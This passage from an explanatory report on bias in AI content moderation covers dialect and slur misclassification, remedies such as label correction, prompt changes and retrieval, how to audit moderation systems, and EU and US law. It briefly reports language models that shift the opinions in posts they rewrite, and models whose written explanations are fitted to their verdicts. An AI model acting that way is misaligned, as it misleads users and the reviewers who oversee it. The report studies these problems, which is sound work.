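| Discouraging use of dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets only | 13.7% | 92.6 | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 91.6 | 1.53 |

Correcting the labels worked best. The researchers had GPT-3 translate toxic-labelled AAE tweets into White-aligned English, then relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier judged its translation non-toxic. This changed 954 labels, 12% of the toxic labels on AAE tweets. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average. The researchers warn against using the method on a real platform, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE. The lower F1 score may not mean that the classifier got worse, because the test labels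 also contained the annotators' mistakes, and a classifier that stopped repeating those mistakes would score lower.

Combining balancing with adversarial training helped a little more. In Iftimie and Zinn's unbalanced data, adversarial training had almost no effect on the gap between AAE and White-aligned English in how often the classifier recognised harmless tweets. After balancing, it reduced the gap from 19.9 points to 13.5. Some of that reduction came from more errors on White-aligned tweets, as the share wrongly labelled "hateful" rose from 2.3% to 5.8%. For AAE tweets, wrongful "abusive" labels fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but wrongful "hateful" labels rose from 1.5% to 4.4%.

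Later work on LLMs has had similarly uneven results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each AAE tweet had a counterpart with the same meaning in Standard American English. They then retrained a small Llama model to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the retraining narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones improved. Results were also mixed when the model rated the two versions side by side. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs, worked better than retraining, but that study tested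 writing and sentiment labels, not moderation.

### Rewriting the prompt

Changing a prompt takes little effort and can work very well. Adding an explanation of the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, with examples, removed most of GPT-4's mistaken flags on replies to hate speech.

Definitions alone have done less for reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight LLM-based systems on the 300 posts that community members had labelled. Two were guard models that couldn't take new instructions in this test, and one of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. The other six judged the posts once with a bare task description and once with explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions helped four of them and made two, Llama 3 and WildChat, worse. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every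 post as reclaimed would have been right that often. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and they did so only with the definitions.

All the systems did worst on posts containing the n-word, where they agreed with the annotators' majority verdict at a rate near or below chance. But the annotators had hardly agreed with one another about those posts, so their majority verdict was an unreliable standard. The general LLMs in the test included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Newer ones may follow definitions better, but some of the 2026 models that Wang and Song tested still under-protected women after receiving a definition that covered them.

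Some posts can't be labelled correctly without context, however precise the definition. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send it to a 13-year-old, or an older sister might send it while planning a surprise present. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two cases. The researchers know of no public test set for grooming, coercion or scams that pairs the same message with different contexts in this way, so nobody can say how much moderation models would improve if they were given the whole conversation.

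Information about the author made human annotators more lenient, but it doesn't reliably do the same for models, so giving it to them is riskier. When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of each tweet, two of their three models became less biased, but only when they saw one tweet at a time. When the models compared both versions of a tweet side by side, naming the dialect increased the bias in two of them. Side-by-side comparison also increased bias without the labels, widening the average gap in DeepSeek-V3's ratings by 52%. A system that ranks posts for human review makes similar comparisons, although these models were rating character traits, not deciding what to remove.

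Telling a model to be fair sometimes helps. In the same study, an instruction to rate both dialects without bias narrowed many of the gaps, occasionally by more than retraining did. But the effect depended on the wording and varied between runs, so an improvement in one test may not last after someone edits the prompt.

### Letting the model look up a community's explanations

An operator can also give the model knowledge that its training data lacked. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the post and adds them to the prompt. Das and colleagues used this technique in Mod-Guide, a tool that advises people on posts that might hurt Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities.

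The 22 contributors, 11 Hindu and 11 Chakma, spent a month in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups. They shared posts that platform moderators or friends from the majority had considered unproblematic, and explained what was wrong with each one, drawing on scripture, human-rights documents and their own lives. This produced 53 examples about Hindus and 79 about Chakmas. When a user enters a text, the tool finds related examples and explanations, and GPT-4 writes feedback in Bengali in one of five roles: teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector.

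Many Indigenous people live in the country's south-eastern hills. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the area that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 on its own did not flag anything in the post as hurtful. When given the contributors' explanations, it labelled the post dismissive and suggested replacing it with an invitation to talk. An expert on Indigenous rights considered the second answer more accurate. In another case, the tool flagged a demeaning term for Indigenous people but missed an obscenity aimed at Indigenous women.

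The evaluation was small, and it doesn't show how well Mod-Guide would handle a new post. The researchers tested it on examples from the collection it could search, so it could look up the community's explanation of the post it was judging. They included no harmless posts, so the false positive rate is unknown. Two experts checked the answers to ten posts. A statistical test showed that retrieval changed the wording of the feedback, but not that it made the feedback better. Fifteen users chose the most useful feedback, but they compared the five roles, not versions with and without retrieval. Preferences differed between Bengali and Indigenous users, but not detectably between religions.

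The design still has advantages over retraining. A community can add or correct an explanation at any time, and a user can trace the advice back to it. Mod-Guide also mostly gives advice, which suits such contested material. The post about the army was condescending, but it was also an argument about government policy, so suggesting a more polite version is easier to defend than deleting the post.

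### Fewer wrongful flags, more missed abuse

Any remedy that works by making a model more lenient will also let through more abuse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts in a dialect are abusive. A system that flags 4% of the harmless posts and 80% of the abusive ones would wrongly flag 396 posts and miss 20 abusive ones. If the operator raises the threshold until the system flags only 2% of the harmless posts, it might catch only 60% of the abusive ones. It would then wrongly flag 198 fewer posts but miss 20 more abusive ones.

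Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A wrongful flag may remove a joke or contribute to a suspension, while a missed threat may drive its target off the platform. Sabadin and colleagues point out that both errors can harm the same people. Leniency towards a dialect exposes its speakers to abuse from others who write in it, and leniency towards a slur also lets outsiders use it as an attack.

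Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, after adding a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the study. But the model also became more lenient in general, with its average violation score falling by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers warn that it could miss more real attacks.

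The prompt about use and mention gave a much better trade-off, because GPT-4 still caught nearly as much real hate. The model became better at distinguishing hateful posts from those that only mention hateful language, rather than just becoming more lenient. Changing a classifier's threshold can't improve its ability to make that distinction. In Ghimire's test of an older classifier, no useful single threshold would have treated the dialects equally. Separate thresholds could narrow the gap, but the system would have to guess each author's dialect, and abusers could imitate the dialect with the more lenient threshold.

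Many debiasing studies don't report whether classifiers that flag fewer harmless posts also miss more abuse. Xia and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, for example, measured how many harmless AAE tweets their classifiers flagged, but not how much abuse in AAE the classifiers missed. Readers can't work this out from the overall accuracy figures, because most of the tweets were in other varieties of English.

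### What a more capable model can't fix

Greater capability helps most when the text itself contains the answer and the training data included enough similar language. This may be why the stronger guard models in Sabadin and colleagues' tests improved in most languages but hardly at all in Arabic or in Hindi typed in Latin letters.

Making a model more capable can strengthen other biases. A model that predicts text better is also better at picking up what a dialect or a party name usually implies, including the stereotypes. Larger versions of Qwen and Llama, for example, were more biased by politicians' names when judging sentiment. Civelli and colleagues found that political personas from the same camp agreed with one another more closely, and differed more from the opposing camp, in larger models than in smaller ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that making models larger did not remove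 their hidden prejudice against AAE.

Some posts also don't contain enough information to be classified on their own. Even a more capable model can't determine from one sentence whether a slur was used between friends or strangers. The rest of the thread might settle that, but it won't settle cases where members of the targeted group would disagree even with full context. Someone at the platform then has to decide whose judgement the model should follow.

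## How can a system in use be tested, overseen and contested?

Once a platform has decided whose judgement its model should follow, it has to check whether the model does so on real posts. Most of the studies described so far used old tweets or invented sentences. An audit of a working system tests the model on what people are posting now, using the platform's current policy and threshold.

### Auditing a moderation system

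The auditors first choose which languages, dialects and targets of abuse to compare, before they see any results. If they compared 20 groups with the platform's average at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would make about one look unfairly treated. They can test an unexpected result on a new sample.

Auditors have to sample at random from everything people tried to post, including what the system blocked. If they sampled only the posts still visible on the site, they would never see a wrongful removal.

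People who know the languages and codes used in the posts then label each post without seeing the system's decision. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram post in which a juice-box emoji stood for Jews, because "juice" and "Jews" sound similar. Annotators who didn't know the code could mark such a post harmless. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because developers had hired few annotators who spoke them.

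The auditors can now calculate a false positive rate and a miss rate for each group. They should publish the counts behind the percentages, because readers easily mistake one kind of error rate for another. EFF reports that, according to leaked Meta documents, the company's system for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". That probably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, but a reader could take it to mean that the system deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts, a far larger number.

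Contrast pairs help explain the errors. If the system wrongly flags posts in African American English (AAE) more often than other posts, native speakers can rewrite some of those AAE posts in Standard American English, and auditors can see whether the verdicts change.

The platform should repeat all this after every change to the model, the policy or the prompt. Running a new version on posts that people have already labelled takes little work. But Sabadin and colleagues advise developers to keep test posts out of the training data and to replace them regularly, because harmful vocabulary changes quickly.

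### How many posts does an audit need?

Suppose the system wrongly flags 2% of one group's harmless posts and 3% of another's. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists. The number of harmless posts they need from each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 2% and 3%, this gives

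7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

Distinguishing a wrongful removal rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 posts per group, but distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Meta reports overall wrongful removal rates close to these lower figures, so a small audit of such a system could easily find no difference even when one group faces twice the risk.

A platform's staff can avoid most of this labelling. They already know how often the system flags each group's posts, so they need labels only for the flagged ones. If the system flags 3% of one group's posts, two-thirds of them wrongly, and 4% of the other's, three-quarters of them wrongly, then it wrongly flags 2% of the first group's posts and 3% of the second's. Labelling about 40 flagged posts per group would detect that difference just as reliably, although with so few posts a single careless annotator could change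 the result. Outsiders can't do this unless the platform shows them what it removed.

Miss rates are harder to measure because harmful posts are rare. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 15% one takes about 680 harmful posts per group. Only 0.29% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected were hateful, so finding 680 by random sampling would mean labelling around 235,000 tweets per group.

Auditors can concentrate their sampling where harmful posts are more common. In the same study, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores contained about half of the hateful ones. Roughly one in 22 of these high-scoring tweets was hateful, compared with one in 670 of the rest. But the rest include the abuse that the classifier recognises least, so auditors also need to sample some low-scoring posts and give each one more weight in the calculation to make up for sampling them less heavily.

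### Groups that the platform doesn't record

A platform can usually tell what language a post is in, but it may have no record of whether the author is Black, gay or Muslim. Collecting that information is risky because a list of gay users or government critics could leak, or a government could demand it.

European law restricts the use of such data but makes an exception for checking bias. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this exception from providers of high-risk AI systems to providers and users of other AI systems, on the grounds that bias can arise there too. Under the conditions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a company must show that the work is strictly necessary and that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete the data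 once it has corrected the bias.

The company may not let others see the data, which could make an independent audit difficult. The law also does not require anyone to look for bias, so a platform that prefers not to know can choose not to collect the information.

Auditors could instead guess people's group from how they write, but wrong guesses hide bias. Suppose the system wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts in AAE and 2% of other harmless posts. If only half of the posts that a dialect classifier labels as AAE really are, the auditors will measure a rate of 3% for the posts with that label. The measured gap would be half the real one, and the auditors would need 3,800 posts per group to detect it instead of 1,140.

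A platform can avoid guessing users' race or sexual orientation by recruiting volunteers who state their own, though these volunteers may not write like the rest of their group. Tests with contrast pairs require no information about users, so a platform has little excuse for not running at least those.

### One threshold or several?

The same toxicity score may mean different things in different languages. When Sabadin and colleagues tested a multilingual toxicity classifier, its typical score for harmless sentences that resembled hate was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A platform that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would treat Portuguese speakers much more harshly without intending to. It could reduce this disparity by setting a separate threshold for each language.

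A platform can set a different threshold for each language and still apply the same rule to everyone, because the same score can mean different things in different languages. Suppose that three-quarters of the French posts scoring 0.8 are harmful, but only a quarter of the Portuguese ones. A single threshold of 0.8 would then remove Portuguese posts on much weaker evidence. Choosing thresholds at which French and Portuguese posts are equally likely to be harmful would hold both languages to the same standard of proof, although their false positive rates could still differ.

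This reply works better for languages than for groups of people. A platform can see which language a post is in, but to apply a separate threshold to Black authors, it would have to guess each author's race and then judge identical words differently. Separate thresholds are also useless where a model can barely tell harmful posts from harmless ones, as in the Arabic results described earlier.

A less contentious option is to vary only the threshold for human review. The platform could send more Arabic posts to Arabic-speaking moderators without changing the threshold at which the software removes posts on its own.

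### Sending cases to people

Sabadin and colleagues recommend that platforms send uncertain cases in badly served languages to reviewers who speak the language. This misses posts that a model misclassifies with high confidence. If it gives a hateful post in romanised Hindi a score near 0, nobody will review the post. Moderators therefore also need to review a random sample of the posts that the model classified with high confidence.

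The severity of a decision, as well as uncertainty, can be a reason to involve a person. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that removing an entire account deserves more thorough review than hiding a comment, because of the financial and emotional harm. They would generally let anyone about to lose access to a platform speak to a person there, with exceptions for cases such as spam.

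Milder penalties reduce the harm of a mistake. A comment system can warn the author before publication, as Coral did, and a platform can add a label to a post or show it to fewer people. If these measures don't count towards a suspension, small differences in error rates no longer build up into large differences in who loses an account. But authors may not notice that fewer people are being shown their post, and so may not challenge it.

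### Do human reviewers correct the model?

Human review helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Griffin and Stallman cite research on "automation bias", people's tendency to trust software and defer to its decisions. They expect overworked moderators with demanding quotas to approve automated decisions without much thought.

Reviewers don't always defer to a model. The officials who checked the UK government's Consult tool changed its answer for 27% of responses, but they were evaluating the tool, not moderating posts under time pressure. They may have left the other answers unchanged because they agreed with them or because they deferred to the tool.

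A platform could find out how much its moderators defer to the model by hiding the model's verdict from a random half of them. If those who saw the verdict agreed with it much more often than those who didn't, they were probably deferring. The platform should hide the model's written explanation as well, since Liu and colleagues found that such explanations can be written to fit the verdict.

### Reasons and appeals

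Suppose the woman from the town meeting receives a notice that her post broke the rules. To contest the decision, she needs to know which rule and which words were at issue, and whether a person or a program decided. She also needs room to add context the model may have lacked, such as "I was quoting what someone called me".

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) recommends that users be able to supply such context and that human moderators decide appeals promptly. The Oversight Board reached similar conclusions in June 2026, in its first case about a permanently disabled account. The Board agreed with the ban on the account's owner, who had posted threats of violence against a journalist, but *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* also criticises Meta's general handling of bans. It calls for detailed reasons for bans, including the part automation played, and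 for appeals in which users can explain themselves in writing and people review borderline cases first.

Meta's Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes the Board's finding that many users believed no human had been involved, even in appeals over long-standing accounts with large followings. Users can't check these impressions without better information from Meta.

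Griffin and Stallman argue that having a person review every contested decision would be neither practical nor desirable, citing a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Whether it is practical depends on how many people appeal and how long each review takes. If commenters contested 1% of those comment removals, about 400 full-time moderators could spend one minute on each appeal, which is very little time to understand a joke between strangers. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 4,000 moderators. Facebook alone had 15,000 when Griffin and Stallman wrote, so neither number is impossible.

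They propose instead a smaller, better-paid team of experts who study representative samples of decisions and correct the system. The experts would find patterns that individual appeals can't reveal. But this would not restore the woman's post unless someone also looked at her case. A platform could use experts to find the patterns and still have a person decide serious complaints.

Experts still need to check a sample of decisions because many people never appeal. They may not know that they can, may find the form only in a language they read badly, or may expect to lose. Men and other more privileged users tend to appeal more often. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, receives 500 appeals and reverses 200 removals. If experts then check a random sample of the other 9,500 and find that 10% were removed wrongly, there were about 950 more mistakes. Appeals would have revealed only 200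 of about 1,150 errors, or 17%. If the experts divided their sample by language, they could also see which language groups were affected by the errors that appeals missed.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the woman several rights if she lives in the EU. When a platform removes or demotes her post, Article 17 requires it to tell her why and whether it used automated means. Article 20 lets her complain to the platform for free. Someone who reported abuse can also complain if the platform left it up. If the complaint fails, she can take it to an independent dispute-settlement body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

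Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman read this as requiring people to supervise the complaints system, but not necessarily to examine each complaint. If they are right, a platform could lawfully let a language model handle most complaints, which EFF's recommendation would rule out.

The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to freedom of expression, public debate and elections. They must pay for a yearly independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require, under both the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act, that risk assessments report performance in the languages users speak.

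Enforcement is also uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for data access by researchers. In 2025, the European Commission confirmed breaches of the DSA for the first time and fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, adds only limited oversight. Ordinary content moderation isn't on its list of high-risk uses. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for others to August 2028. The amendments also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built into the largest platforms and gave it clearer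 powers to demand information and carry out inspections, though it can enforce only the duties in the Act.

### Does the law cover biased rewording?

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models shift the opinions in posts they edit, and argue that neither law is likely to prevent this. The AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for such shifts. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce systemic risks, but a slight slant in someone's post probably doesn't qualify as one. The high-risk rules cover systems intended to influence voting, and a rewriting button isn't intended to do that, even if it has that effect.

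The Act's labelling rules offer little help either. Those who publish AI-generated text must disclose its origin only when they are informing the public on matters of public interest, and human editorial review can remove even that duty. A separate rule requires developers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. This rule began to apply on 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market in early August. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning. A developer might claim this exemption for a rewriting tool, but a tool that turns opposition to gun control into support would seem to fall outside it.

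The argument is less clear-cut under the DSA. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased rewording could harm free expression and public debate, but they doubt that judges would call it a systemic risk without proof that it changes opinions or votes. Yet the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess "foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones. A regulator could therefore argue that a platform must at least test its rewriting tool, even if nobody has shown that the tool changed an election. A duty to test would not make every slanted edit illegal.

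### Political neutrality in American law

American rules on political neutrality apply more directly to government purchases than to platforms. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It barred developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless users asked for them or could readily see them. Because the rule mainly addresses deliberate bias, it would be harder to apply to a model that had picked up a political leaning from its training text without anyone intending it.

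A US law that forced platforms to moderate neutrally would face a constitutional obstacle. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could moderate political speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. But the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to create the ideological balance it prefers.

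EFF also recommends keeping governments out of such decisions. It asks lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. A government that defines neutrality can use the definition against its opponents, but so can a platform's owner. Publishing the instructions given to a model is a more modest safeguard that does not require anyone to define neutrality. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's slant on abortion to a particular guideline because X had published the prompt.

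### Who checks the platforms?

The Oversight Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed Meta's March 2026 announcement that it would move to more advanced AI moderation. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw possible benefits for wrongly removed posts and low-resource languages, but asked Meta to run regular audits of actual performance and publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. EFF also recommends regular bias audits, with particular attention to marginalised communities and low-resource languages, and wants companies to audit outside firms that supply their moderation.

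On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced research that should lead to industry-wide guidance. It asked for public comments on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when to send cases to people, how to handle appeals, and how outsiders might audit the systems. The announcement contained no findings, and the guidance had apparently not appeared by early December.

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system. Few outside researchers have comparable access, and it could help the Board identify problems that don't appear in public data. But Meta funds the Board through a trust, and other researchers can't check conclusions drawn from confidential evidence unless Meta releases the error rates and samples behind them.
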